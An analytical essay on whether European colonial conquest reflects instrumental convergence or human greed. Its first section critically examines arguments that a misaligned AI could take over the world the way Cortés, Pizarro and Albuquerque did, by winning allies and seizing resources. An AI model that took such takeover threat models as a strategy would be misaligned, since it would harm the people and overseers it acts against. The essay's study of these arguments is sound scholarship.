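# Colonial Resource Extraction: Instrumental Convergence or Human Greed?

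## The colonial analogy and the argument it is meant to support

From the late fifteenth century to the twentieth, European states, trading companies and settlers took control of most of the Americas, Africa and Australia, and large parts of Asia. They seized land, forced people to work and shipped home silver, gold and other resources. Some people who warn about advanced artificial intelligence cite this history as a precedent. They argue that a stronger party took what it wanted from weaker ones, and that a machine more capable than humanity might do the same.

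The dispute is about the colonizers' motives. They may have done what almost any capable agent would do, because land, labor and metal are useful for almost any goal. Or they may have acted on human appetites for gold, honor and converts, in which case the analogy projects those appetites onto machines that need not have them. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic, wrote in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, that no law of complex systems turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors".

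Critics of the AI industry also use the word "colonial" to describe how companies treat people now. In *The Silicon Conquistadors*, Lobo describes firms that profit from their users' data and send data work to underpaid workers in Kenya and Colombia. This criticism applies whether or not AI systems ever have goals.

### Ends and means

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach a final goal. An agent here is anything that acts toward goals, such as a person, a company, or possibly a computer program. Suppose a woman wants to open a bakery and her brother wants to sail round the world. Their final goals have almost nothing in common, but both have reason to save money, and someone who knew neither plan could still guess that they would want more money.

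Instrumental convergence is the thesis that a wide range of agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals, such as gaining resources. The thesis matters most for misaligned AI, meaning an AI system whose goals differ from what its makers or users intended. If the thesis is right, conquest by such a system could be a worry even if nobody designed it to want conquest. A system with an odd but peaceful-sounding goal would still have a use for electricity and computing hardware, which people already own.

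The bakery example doesn't explain why anyone would take money from someone else. Both siblings have reason to want money, but neither robs a bank. A reason to want something is not by itself a reason to take it from whoever has it, and much of the argument over colonial history concerns that difference.

### What the colonizers took

In Mexico and Peru the Spanish first took worked gold and silver from rulers and temples and melted much of it down. Then they turned to mining, which required workers. The Spanish crown granted its conquerors encomiendas, rights to the tribute and labor of a group of Indigenous people. In Peru the colonial government ran the mita, a rotating forced-labor draft that supplied workers to the silver mines and to the mines that produced mercury for refining the silver. Little of this was wholly new, since the Aztec and Inca states had already collected tribute and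 labor from their subjects. The Spanish often took over the existing arrangements and worked through the local lords who ran them.

In Australia and much of North America, British settlers mainly wanted land for farms and grazing, and drove off the people who lived on it. The Portuguese in the Indian Ocean went after ports to control the trade that passed through them. Across the Atlantic world, European traders bought enslaved Africans and shipped them to work on plantations and in mines.

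All these things were useful to the people who took them. Saying so explains something about the takers and excuses nothing.

### Winning a conquest and wanting one

Much of the writing that uses the analogy is instead about whether a small party can beat a very large one. Kokotajlo (2020), an AI researcher writing for the research group AI Impacts, gives the fullest version. He argues that an AI starting with few resources would not necessarily need something like godlike technology to take over the world. His examples are three Iberian conquerors of the early 1500s.

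Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, against an empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace and for a while ruled through him. Cortés's expedition was illegal, and when the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him, he defeated it and absorbed the survivors. The people of the capital, Tenochtitlán, then revolted, and the Spaniards fought their way out with heavy losses. By the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so more than 98% of his fighters were Indigenous. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with them and ruled them as well.

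Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised the emperor a peaceful meeting, captured him there in an ambush, and gave orders through him for months before killing him. The Spanish then governed through puppet rulers while putting down repeated rebellions and fighting among themselves. They did not have secure control until 1572.

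Afonso de Albuquerque, the least famous of the three, commanded Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean, usually about a thousand men at a time. Between 1506 and 1513 he carried out a plan to seize the strategic ports of the richest trading region in the world. His opponents had gunpowder and, in several battles, more cannons than he did.

Technology helped all three men, but Kokotajlo doubts that it was enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home, they would not have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better. He guesses that they would have lacked strategic and diplomatic skill, which the Europeans had learned from earlier conquests and first contacts, and which their opponents had had no chance to learn. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk later the same year, he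 turned this into a general model. In his model, a takeover is mostly a matter of getting people to obey you. The newcomer offers a better rallying point than the rival claimants, wins a battle, gains allies by winning and takes those allies into the next battle.

Kokotajlo says that he is no historian and that a set of case studies proves nothing about AI. When readers objected that disease accounted for much of the conquerors' success, he added a caveat confining the lesson to times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. The case of Afonso answers those readers better, since by Kokotajlo's account neither plague nor civil war contributed to Afonso's success. But Afonso also had more support from home than Cortés and Pizarro, and he sought harbors, not whole empires. In the original essay, Kokotajlo denies that the conquistadors had only a few successes among many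 failed attempts. Asked about this at the talk, he allowed that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar, and that Cortés and Pizarro had come close to the same end. Those failures do not undermine his modest conclusion that a small force can occasionally conquer a very large society without an overwhelming advantage.

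None of this explains why anyone would want to conquer. Kokotajlo's accounts take the goal as given. Cortés lands in order to conquer the Aztecs, and Pizarro in order to conquer the Incas. The military story would be the same whether Cortés wanted Mexico for its gold or for the glory of God. Kokotajlo guessed from these two cases that there would be a third such conqueror, searched, and found Afonso, whom he had never heard of before that morning. That is a fair test of whether small forces win, but it doesn't show how often capable strangers choose to fight, because a search for conquerors leaves out those who traded for a season and sailed home.

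Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, deliberately separates the question of whether AI could defeat humanity from whether and why it might attack. His post *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone if they were aimed at doing so for whatever reason, and it leaves the second question to later posts. Others are less careful, or are only considering a fight. The host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, discussing what a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could do, compared it to a group with guns meeting a group with swords. The group with guns would have a large advantage in a fight, but the two groups could also trade.

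A short form of the comparison, "guns against sticks", is attributed to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks humanity cannot control superintelligence. His own words in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* are grimmer. He says that whenever a more technologically advanced civilization visited a more primitive one, "the results were genocide ..." He adds that the victims always wondered how anyone could kill them with "those fire sticks and biological blankets".

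This goes further than Kokotajlo, because it is about what stronger parties do, not only what they can do. It is also too strong. Epidemics and forced labor killed enormous numbers of people in Mexico and Peru, but extermination was not the plan of the Spanish, who needed them as workers and taxpayers. The remark also gives no motive. Yampolskiy gives one elsewhere, in an interview with Triggernometry (2026), where he says an AI would harm people because it wanted to do something else and did not care about them, not because it hated them. It might cool the whole planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold, or turn the planet into fuel for a journey to another galaxy. He calls these examples ungrounded hypotheticals. His reasoning here follows the logic of instrumental convergence and does not refer to colonizers.

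The same split runs through an essay that pairs thirteen dangers of superintelligence with historical precedents. Its colonial cases (Cortés, Pizarro, the Portuguese forts, the British in Australia, the European partition of Africa) all stand under the heading of power asymmetry. For instrumental convergence the essay turns to other material:

- Jacobins, Bolsheviks, and Cuban and Iranian revolutionaries, who wanted very different societies and all went for the police, the press and the courts;
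- the medieval Church and the Jesuits, who set out to save souls and sought influence over kings and schools;
- government agencies such as the US Department of Homeland Security, whose powers grew well beyond the original task;
- cancer cells, which redirect the body's blood supply and evade its immune system.

The revolutionaries are a sensible choice to illustrate convergence, which is the claim that different ends lead to the same means, because the founders of the Islamic Republic of Iran plainly did not want what the Bolsheviks wanted. Cancer is a weaker example, since a tumor has no plans and natural selection among cells explains what it does. But the essay does not sort its examples cleanly. It lists the British East India Company as an example of power, although the company's story sounds much more like convergence, since a firm that set out to trade ended up with an army, tax collectors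 and a large part of India. The passage on Africa moves directly from European states that extracted labor and resources for their own purposes to a misaligned AI that carves up the world's resources for its own. The essay gives no argument that an AI *would* do this, only examples chosen to show that it *could*.

### The argument in three steps

To say anything about what an AI would want, the colonial analogy has to carry an argument of roughly this form:

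1. Colonizers took resources because those resources served whatever ends they had.
2. That usefulness led them to take the resources from the people who held them, instead of trading for them or staying away.
3. The same holds for an AI whose ends nobody knows.

People who use the analogy seldom spell all of this out, and the three claims need quite different kinds of support.

The claim that colonizers took resources because they were useful is a claim about their motives. It is more plausible if colonizers with different goals sought the same resources, and less plausible if they wanted gold for its own sake or kept accumulating more than they could use. Showing that the resources turned out to be useful is not enough to establish the claim, because a thief who steals for the thrill can still spend the money.

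The step from usefulness to seizure is the easiest to miss, because in the famous cases the seizure has already happened. As Kokotajlo describes Afonso's campaign, the Portuguese planned to join the Indian Ocean trade directly, cutting out the middlemen between Asia and Europe, and to conquer the ports so that nobody else could trade there. The value of the goods explains the first part of the plan. Explaining the second also requires rivals worth shutting out, a fair chance of winning and a willingness to kill people for a larger share. The chance of winning also affects motive indirectly, because the easier victory looks, the more tempting seizure becomes to someone who already wants the goods. If circumstances like these led people to seize useful things, then what follows for AI depends on whether an AI would find itself in similar circumstances, and the usefulness of resources alone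 cannot settle that.

The analogy also has to carry over from colonizers to machines. Colonizers had various ends, but they were all people who had to eat, pay their crews and answer to a king. "Whatever ends they had" therefore covers a narrow range compared with the ends a machine might have. A defender of the analogy can reply that this makes no difference, because resources are useful for ends across the wider range too. That may well be right, but it is the thesis of instrumental convergence itself, which needs its own defense, and Cortés then only illustrates it.

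Refuting the argument would not make AI safe. Even if every conquistador had acted purely from greed, an AI without greed might still have good reason to take what people own, though the argument for that would need support other than the sixteenth-century conquests.

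## Wanting resources as a means and wanting them for themselves

An agent that wants something only as a means stops wanting it once it no longer helps. Greed is wanting more of something than one has any use for, and not being satisfied by what one gets. A "use" here must be some result other than having the thing. Otherwise a miser's enjoyment of looking at his gold would count as a use, and nobody would count as greedy.

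Both kinds of wanting can lead to the same act, so you learn very little about someone's motive from seeing them take gold once. You learn more from seeing what they do when more gold would no longer help.

### Four tests and a woodpile

Suppose two neighbors, Ruth and Karl, cut firewood for the winter. Ruth wants the wood to keep her house warm, while Karl wants it for its own sake. An ordinary winter takes five loads, and the worst either of them remembers took eight. In October both are out cutting, and nobody watching could tell that their motives differ.

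*Does the agent stop when its end is met?* Ruth stops at eight loads. Karl goes on cutting.

*Would a cheaper substitute satisfy the want?* If the town offered to pipe in heat for less than the cost of cutting wood, Ruth would sign up and stop cutting. Karl might sign up too, but he would keep cutting.

*Does the person stop acquiring more when storing it costs more than it is worth to them?* Each shed holds eight loads, and space for a ninth rents for $20 a winter. Ruth thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance of a winter bad enough to need the ninth load, which would then save her $100 on emergency fuel. That makes the load worth $2 to her ($100 ÷ 50), so she doesn't rent the space. Karl rents space for a ninth load, and then for a tenth.

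One test is whether the agent spends what it gathers or keeps it. By late January, Ruth has burned half her firewood, while Karl is sitting in his coat next to a full shed.

Any one of these tests can mislead. If emergency fuel cost $2,000, the ninth load would be worth $40 to Ruth and she would rent the space. A passer-by who saw only the rented space would mistake her for someone like Karl. She might turn down the piped heat because she doesn't trust the town to keep it running. A full shed in January could be sensible if the storms come in February. Applying the tests fairly requires knowing what the agent expected to happen, and several results that agree are much stronger evidence than one.

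### Why never having enough doesn't prove greed

Now suppose wood starts disappearing at night. Eight loads in October no longer mean eight loads in January, so Ruth cuts more. She hires a boy to watch the shed and pays him in wood, so she has to cut even more. She may never be able to stop safely, although she still only wants a warm house.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that everyone has a "restless desire of power after power" that ends only in death. He thought people seek more power because they cannot otherwise be sure of keeping the means to live well that they already have, and not always because they hope for greater pleasure or cannot be content with moderate power.

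Hobbes defined power as a person's present means to obtain some future apparent good, so power is instrumental by definition. He also thought that happiness consists in desire moving from one object to the next, so people want to secure the means of getting things they don't yet want. This is close to the thesis of instrumental convergence, which was later applied to machines.

Hobbes's account implies that a person seeking security should spend. He argued that riches are power when combined with generosity, because they then bring friends and servants, but that otherwise they only expose their owner to envy, "as a Prey". By this reasoning, Karl's full shed makes him less safe.

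Hobbes wrote that some people enjoy contemplating their own power in acts of conquest and carry conquest further than their security requires. Others would gladly live at ease within modest bounds, but they have to expand too, because they couldn't survive for long by defense alone. A few people who love conquest can therefore drive a whole region to acquire more, and an outside observer couldn't tell the reluctant people from the eager ones.

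Aristotle took nearly the opposite view of how much a person needs. In the *Politics*, he defined riches as a number of instruments for use in a household or a state. No craft needs instruments unlimited in number or size, he argued, so the property needed for a good life is limited too. But he said there was no limit to the gains from another kind of wealth-getting, trade for the sake of money. He compared the people who pursue it to Midas, whose insatiable wish turned everything he touched into gold. He complained that they treat money as the only end and use every ability to get it, including the soldier's art, which exists for victory, and the doctor's, which exists for health.

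Aristotle and Hobbes disagree about whether a limited end requires only limited means. Aristotle is right about hammers, since a carpenter doesn't need more of them when a neighboring carpenter buys some. But a king may well need more soldiers when a neighboring king hires some, so Hobbes has the stronger argument in that case.

That suggests a further test, which is to make the agent's holdings safe and see whether its behavior changes. If someone catches the wood thief, Ruth goes back to eight loads, while Karl has no reason to change. The insecurity explanation covers only acquisitions that add to safety, so it doesn't cover a province that ties up more soldiers than it supplies, unless losing the province would be even worse.

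### How a means becomes an end

Ruth and Karl are different people, but John Stuart Mill explained in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861) how one could turn into the other. He wrote that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and that people want it for what it buys. But through long association with those things, they come to want it for itself, often so strongly that they would rather have it than use it. Mill thought the same could happen with power and fame.

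Mill used this observation to defend his theory that happiness is the only thing people ultimately desire, claiming that money had become part of such a person's happiness. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), called this a glaring contradiction, since a person who desires money for itself desires something other than pleasure. Moore may well have been right, but the dispute is about what happiness is, and his objection depends on Mill's observation that some people do want money for itself.

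Wanting a thing for itself isn't enough to count as greed, though. A collector who wants one coin from every year of a reign wants the coins for their own sake, but wants no more once the set is complete. Mill's lover of money is greedy only if no amount would satisfy him.

Mill's case also means that a person's results on the tests can change over time. Someone may pass all four while saving for a house at thirty, but at sixty be unable to say what the money is for. A man could sail for gold to pay his debts and still be looking for gold after he had paid them. Evidence that he set out to pay his debts would then be poor evidence of why he stayed.

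### Wanting more than others have, and goals without an end

Perhaps Karl wants the biggest woodpile in the village. Then he is seeking status, which means wanting more than others have. We can test this by changing the other villagers' piles. If the second-biggest pile burns down, a status-seeker can relax, even though his own pile hasn't grown. If every pile in the village doubles, including his, he is no further ahead than before. Someone who was greedy for wood would be pleased to have twice as much, but would soon want more.

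Two people seeking status can still compete forever, since only one of them can be ahead. Hobbes called this motive glory and listed it as a cause of quarrel separate from competition for gain and fear for one's safety. He said it makes men fight over "a word, a smile". He also pointed out that a reputation for power is power, because it attracts people who need protection, so status may be a means as well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, likewise attributes much human accumulation to social motives such as status.

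A final goal is unbounded if no achievement can complete it. Aristotle's example was medicine, which seeks health without limit, although a doctor can use only so many instruments at a time. Suppose Ruth decided to keep everyone in the country warm. She would never be done, and she would want far more fuel than Karl. But she would still take piped heat if it were cheaper, and she wouldn't pay $20 to store $2 worth of wood. She would burn what she gathered, though she might first save for ten years to build a heating plant, and she would look like a miser until it opened.

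None of this makes the unbounded goal safer for the neighbors. Karl wants wood and has no interest in your house once he has your woodpile, but a person trying to heat the whole country could also burn the beams of your house for fuel.

| What drives the agent | Stops when the end is met? | Takes a cheaper substitute? | Stops when holding costs exceed use? | Spends or keeps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
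| A limited practical goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Spends |
| Insecurity | Only once its holdings are safe | Yes, if it protects as well | Yes, counting safety as a use | Keeps a reserve, spends on allies |
| Status | Only while ahead of others | Only if it impresses as much | Not if the display is worth the cost | Displays it or gives it away |
| An unbounded goal | The end is never met | Yes | Yes | Spends, perhaps after long saving |
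| Greed | No | No | No | Often keeps it |

### Working for chocolate nobody will eat

It is hard to tell from ordinary life whether real people behave like Karl. A lawyer who works eighty hours a week may be saving for retirement or for her children. In *Overearning*, Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) designed an experiment that removed such reasons.

Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes an experiment in which participants sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music. They could press a button that interrupted the music with a noise like sawing wood, and enough presses earned them a chocolate. In a second phase they could eat what they had earned, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any leftovers away. The researchers told one group, the high earners, that each chocolate required 20 presses, and the other, the low earners, that it required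 120.

The high earners expected to eat 3.75 chocolates on average, according to the figures in HuffPost. They earned 10.74 and ate 4.26. The low earners earned about 2.5. Both groups put up with the noise for about as long, although the high earners could have stopped much sooner and enjoyed the music. Hsee and colleagues concluded that people worked until they felt tired rather than until they had enough.

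The high earners fail the first test, since they kept earning chocolate well past what they could eat, and more than half of it went to waste. A second experiment suggests a cause other than greed. Participants earned jokes and had to take them all in within three minutes, so if they earned too many, the jokes went by too fast to enjoy. The ideal number averaged 6.6. Participants who simply started working earned 11.3. When the researchers first asked people how many jokes they wanted, those people earned 6.9 and reported being happier at the end.

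Asking people how much they want probably would not cure an insatiable appetite. Most of these people seem to have wanted a limited amount and lost track of it while working, which Hsee and colleagues call mindless accumulation. An agent can therefore gather far more than it can use without being greedy or having a good reason, which makes it hard to infer motives from the amount of treasure someone gathered.

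Later work suggests that carelessness doesn't fully explain overearning. Zeelenberg, Seuntjens and colleagues (2020), in *When enough is not enough*, found overearning again in a laboratory study of 153 participants, especially among people who scored high on a greed questionnaire. A follow-up survey of 297 people suggested that greedy people overearn because the pursuit of wealth matters more to them, and that they dislike the work as much as anyone else. In another laboratory study, the researchers tested 185 people and then 133 at a second session. Overearning fell the second time, so people do learn from having earned too much, but it didn't disappear, and greedier participants still did more of it. Several of these researchers had also devised the questionnaire, so a replication by a different group would be welcome.

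### Measuring greed as a trait

The questionnaire came from research into what people mean by greed. In *Defining greed*, Seuntjens, Zeelenberg and colleagues (2015) asked 195 students to list everything they associated with greed, then had 215 Dutch and American participants rate 46 resulting features from 1 (unrelated to greed) to 8. Acquisitiveness scored highest, at 7.18, while never being satisfied scored 6.55 and envy 6.30. Status scored 5.24, just low enough for the researchers to class it as peripheral rather than central. This fits their remark that people can be greedy for candy, which doesn't bring status.

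Having no purpose scored only 3.15, so in ordinary speech a person can have clear plans for the money and still be greedy if he is grasping and selfish enough about getting it. In old sources, a priest or rival who called a conqueror greedy may have meant that the man took too much and shared too little. The conqueror could still have had a use for everything he took.

Seuntjens, Zeelenberg and colleagues (2015) developed the scale in *Dispositional greed* with samples totaling 6,092 people. It measures how far a person agrees with seven statements such as "I always want more". The scores predict some behavior. Greedier people kept more for themselves in a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say (300 participants). They also kept more in an ultimatum game, in which the other player can reject the split and leave both with nothing (603 participants).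 In a third study, with 305 participants, they took more from a shared resource.

Most people are moderately greedy by this measure. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans (2022), in *The good, bad and ugly of dispositional greed*, report an average of 2.49 on the five-point scale among 1,300 people, with few scores at either extreme. People agreed most with the statement "One can never have too much money", at 2.82, but it was also the statement least closely related to the overall score. One plausible reason is that Ruth could agree with it too, if she feared thieves or wanted to heat the country. The scale measures whether people always want more, but it is much weaker at measuring why they do.

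Two other findings don't fit the picture of a miser well. A study of about 4,000 Dutch adolescents, which Zeelenberg and Breugelmans summarize, linked greed to having more income, but also to spending more, saving less often and being in debt more often. Karl in his cold house is therefore only one kind of greedy person, and the fourth test alone can't rule out greed in someone who spends everything. *A neural perspective on when and why trait greed comes at the expense of others* (Mussel and Hewig, 2019) found that greedy people's selfish choices in a resource game became more pronounced when they played for real money instead of points. If they had wanted only a higher number, points should have motivated them nearly as much.

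Greed may itself be a form of insecurity, as Hobbes might have suspected. The researcher Goedele Krekels speculated that greed is rooted in uncertainty about access to future resources (Hoyer, 2018). If so, one might expect people who grew up poor to be greedier, but according to Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, several studies have found that greed is associated with a wealthy childhood. That counts against the simplest version of the idea, although a rich child can also grow up afraid of losing everything.

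Some of the newer results are less consistent. In *How Greedy People Respond to Missing Discounts*, Rettkowski, Ingendahl and Zeelenberg (2025) first found, with 551 participants, that missing a good discount deterred greedier people less from taking a later, smaller one, but their next two experiments did not reproduce the result. Earlier studies had mostly linked greed to lower life satisfaction, but *How Do Profiles of Greed Map onto Multifaceted Well-Being?*, a study of students, found small to moderate positive links with all four of its measures of well-being. It suggests that the greed scale may partly measure ambition, at least among students, in which case some people who score as greedy simply have large plans.

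### Applying this to people long dead

These experiments show that people sometimes acquire more than they can use, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off and nobody is threatening them. A historian who explains a conquest by greed is therefore appealing to a real motive. But we can't infer why a particular man crossed the Atlantic in 1519 from how the average laboratory volunteer behaves, and historians can't measure his greed with a questionnaire.

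The men who joined colonial expeditions may also have been greedier than average. In a survey of 120,000 Dutch employees that Zeelenberg and Breugelmans cite, greed scores were higher in extractive industries, real estate, banking and insurance, and lower in education, health care and government. Greedy people may choose such work, or the work may make people greedier. Something similar could have happened on expeditions that promised their members a share of the plunder, but this is a guess about sixteenth-century soldiers based on modern employees.

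Hsee cautioned that his results may not apply directly to real life. They are hard to apply to the colonial record because he deliberately gave his participants no heirs to provide for, no creditors and no rivals, while most colonizers had at least one of these. A man who never opened his chest of silver could have been greedy, but he could also have been keeping it for his daughter's dowry or the next war.

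## What gold, honor and conversion were wanted for

Cortés and the people around him wrote a good deal about why the Spaniards came. The case that they came out of greed relies heavily on a few famous lines, some of which changed in translation into English and some of which come from writers who were not there.

### The case for greed, line by line

Bartolomé de las Casas sailed to the Caribbean in 1502 and held an encomienda himself before turning against the conquest in 1514. In *A Short Account of the Destruction of the Indies*, written in 1542 and published in 1552, he says the Christians had killed so many people to get gold "as their ultimate end", out of an "insatiable greed and ambition" greater than the world had ever seen. This is almost explicitly the greed reading, in which gold is a final goal and no amount of it is enough.

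Two other translations, *Brief Account of the Devastation of the Indies* and *Brevissima Relacion*, support this wording, since both have "ultimate aim". But the same sentence adds that the conquerors wanted to climb to ranks far above their birth, and in the *Brief Account* they get rich "and thus rise to a high estate". If they wanted gold in order to rise, then gold was not their ultimate end. Las Casas probably wasn't trying to separate ends from means. He was a Dominican friar, and a friar who said that men had made gold their ultimate end meant that they had put it in the place of God, a sin they could commit even if they wanted gold for what it could buy.

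The most quoted line is Cortés's supposed remark that "we Spaniards" suffer from a disease only gold can cure. Sánchez (2019), in *Hernán Cortés y la enfermedad del oro*, traces it to a history that Francisco López de Gómara published in 1552, 33 years after the event. Gómara's version doesn't include the words "Spaniards" or "only". In it, Cortés asks an envoy of the Aztec emperor Moctezuma to send some gold, because he and his companions have a sickness of the heart that gold heals.

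Gómara never went to America. He knew Cortés from about 1540 and served as his household chaplain, so he may have heard the story from Cortés himself. But two members of the expedition, Andrés de Tapia and Bernal Díaz del Castillo, described the same meeting and mentioned no sickness. In Díaz's account, Cortés asks the envoy to fill a soldier's helmet with grains of gold, to compare with gold from Spanish rivers and send to the emperor. Sánchez thinks Cortés may never have made the remark about sickness, but still takes the sickness to mean avarice and denies that the remark was a trick. A trick seems at least possible, since doctors of the time put gold leaf in medicines for the heart. Even if the remark was a confession, it describes a want that gold could satisfy, because a patient stops taking medicine when he is well.

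The harshest descriptions come from the Nahua, the people of central Mexico who included the Aztecs. The Franciscan missionary Bernardino de Sahagún collected them for *General History of the Things of New Spain*, now called the Florentine Codex. His sources were elders who had lived in the Aztec capital during the war, and he gathered their accounts around 1553 to 1555, more than thirty years later. When Moctezuma's nobles met the Spaniards on the road with golden banners and necklaces, the Spaniards grabbed the gold "like monkeys" and were "piggishly wanting it", according to the translation from Nahuatl in Wired Humanities' *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 12*. Sahagún's own Spanish version, in the column beside it, is far milder and describes the Spaniards as pleased with the gold, which they valued highly.

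Translators also differ over the next scene, in which the Spaniards enter Moctezuma's private storehouse. *Malinche Begs Mexicas to Help Spaniards* (Fitch, 2004) reproduces a version in which they are "dominated by their greed", while in Wired Humanities' *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 18* they hurry in everywhere "as though covetous and greedy". The words "as though" suit an eyewitness account, because the witnesses could see the men's faces but not how they planned to use the money.

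We can learn more from what the Spaniards did with the treasure than from how they looked. They pulled the gold off the featherwork and left the feathers in the courtyard for their Indigenous allies. Cerritos College's *An Aztec Remembers the Conquest of Mexico* describes them burning whatever was not gold at another treasure house and melting the gold into ingots. Nobody who loved these things as objects would have done that. They wanted metal they could weigh and divide. This is consistent with needing money to pay bills, but a miser who loved money for its own sake would also have melted the gold down.

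The famous line attributed to Bernal Díaz, that the conquerors came "to serve God, and also to get rich", is the wording of a modern summary of his *The Memoirs of the Conquistador Bernal Diaz del Castillo*. In the translation that Project Gutenberg hosts, the passage usually behind the line is a complaint. Díaz, writing in 1568, almost fifty years after he marched with Cortés, mourns comrades who served God and their emperor and "gave light to those who lived in darkness". He says they died without reward and did not even get wealth, "although this is the goal of all men". He clearly saw no need to excuse the wish for wealth.

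Adam Smith wrote more than 250 years after Cortés landed, but he supported the others' accusation with an argument. Greek cities founded colonies when they had more people than their land could feed, and Rome did so when poor citizens demanded farms. The European colonies in America "arose from no necessity", Smith wrote in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). They proved very useful, but nobody understood how when they were founded, so usefulness can't have been the motive. He concluded that a "sacred thirst of gold" had carried Cortés to Mexico and Pizarro to Peru. When such men reached an unknown coast, he wrote, they first asked whether there was gold, and the answer decided whether they settled or left.

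Smith is right that nobody in Spain needed Mexico in order to live, but gold could still have been a means to something else, just as savings are for a person who wants to open a bakery. Smith's explanation of the gold-seekers is also closer to bad judgment than to greed. He calls the search for new mines perhaps the most disadvantageous lottery in the world, and blames the "absurd confidence" that almost everyone has in his own luck. The gold-seekers may have had plans for the gold, as people who buy lottery tickets usually do for the prize.

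### What a stated motive can prove

Nearly all of these writers wanted something from their readers. Las Casas addressed his book to Prince Philip, the heir to the Spanish throne, and asked that the crown stop licensing conquests. He told the prince that kings allow evils only because nobody tells them. Blaming the colonists' greed suited that appeal, since a king could restrain greedy subjects without admitting fault. Díaz wanted encomiendas for himself and the other veterans, and in 1550 he attended a royal council in Valladolid that debated whether to grant them permanently. The Nahua elders were describing the men who had destroyed their city.

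Las Casas, who hated the conquest, and Díaz, who was proud of it, both say that the conquerors wanted riches, so we can safely believe it. But we can't learn from either of them whether the conquerors wanted riches as a means to something else or for their own sake. A man might say "I came to get rich" because he had debts and four daughters to provide for, or because no amount would ever satisfy him.

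The reasons for wanting gold, honor and conversion may well have differed from man to man. Sánchez quotes another writer's view that each Spaniard had his own mix of material, psychological and religious motives, so an expedition of 500 men had 500 mixes. The best one can do is take each motive separately and examine how people who held it behaved.

### Gold

Christopher Columbus nearly stated the instrumental view himself when he praised gold because it can be exchanged for anything else. He wrote his *Letter from the Fourth Voyage* to the Spanish monarchs on 7 July 1503, while stranded in Jamaica with worm-eaten ships. In it he says that merchants carry pearls and precious stones to the end of the world to turn them into gold, and that whoever has gold "may do what he will in the world" and may even bring souls to Paradise.

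He was promoting the mines of Veragua, in what is now Panama, and begging the monarchs to restore his offices and honor. That gave him a motive to exaggerate how much gold there was, but much less of a motive to misdescribe what gold was for. He advised against seizing Veragua's gold by force because he thought fair dealing would bring all of it to the royal treasury, "so that not a grain is left".

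One of the things he wanted it for was a crusade. The anthropologist Carol Delaney lays out the evidence. On 26 December 1492, ten weeks after his first landfall, Columbus wrote in his diary that he had urged the monarchs to spend all the profits of the voyage on conquering Jerusalem. Delaney, in *Columbus's Ultimate Goal* (2006), explains that he expected Christ to return soon, and believed that Christians first had to retake the city and convert all peoples. Her evidence varies in quality:

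- The original diary is lost, and historians rely on an abstract that Las Casas made from a copy.
- A letter of March 1493 promises the monarchs enough money within seven years for 5,000 cavalry and 50,000 foot soldiers, but scholars still dispute whether Columbus wrote it.
- A letter to the pope in 1502 names the same numbers, though he may never have sent it.
- On the day before he died in 1506, he ratified a will that provided for a fund to liberate Jerusalem.

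The will is probably the strongest evidence, because a dying man had little left to gain at court. According to Baptist Standard's *Was Christopher Columbus really on a religious crusade* (2011), other historians remained skeptical when Delaney made the case at book length. They may be right that she gives the crusade too much weight, since Columbus also spent a large part of the 1503 letter pleading for his titles and income. But gold could buy both a title and a crusade, so the dispute is over which he cared about more. Delaney also points out that he needed gold to repay the voyage's investors.

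Conquest expeditions were private businesses. Financial History (2016) quotes the historian Matthew Restall, who writes that the Spaniards called them "companies", that all the participants were to some extent investors, and that the captains put up most of the money. A governor of Panama boasted to the king that early expeditions had not drawn on the royal treasury. Restall calls the conquerors "armed entrepreneurs". Kim MacQuarrie, another historian quoted in the article, adds that they usually had the company's contract notarized, even though the company planned to make its money through murder, torture and plunder. For Peru, Pizarro formed a company with Diego de Almagro, and Financial History reports that the two of them and Hernando Luque, a financier in Panama, provided most of the funds.

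*Patterns in Early Spanish Overseas Expansion* (Kicza, 1992) describes how expeditions were financed and how the proceeds were divided. The leader sold or mortgaged what he owned in the colony and borrowed from merchants and officials, so he usually set out deeply in debt. A well-equipped man on foot received one share of the proceeds and a man with a horse received two. Merchants supplied weapons and other goods in return for half a share. Someone who stayed at home but sent a horse could claim a full share, and someone who sent a servant took between a third and a half of what the servant earned. The crown took its fifth and the investors took their shares before anyone else was paid.

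Suppose a company of 100 foot soldiers and 20 horsemen melted down gold worth 50,000 pesos. The crown would take 10,000. If the captain and his lieutenants held 40 shares and the backers held 20, there would be 200 shares in all, each worth 200 pesos. A foot soldier who had borrowed 150 pesos for his sword, armor and food would have 50 left after repaying the debt. Real payouts could be smaller. Díaz reports an accusation that Cortés gave his men only 80 pesos each from the treasure of the last Aztec emperor. Men who had just plundered one of the richest cities in the world could therefore still be poor, and an onlooker who saw them leave at once to look for more might easily have called them insatiable.

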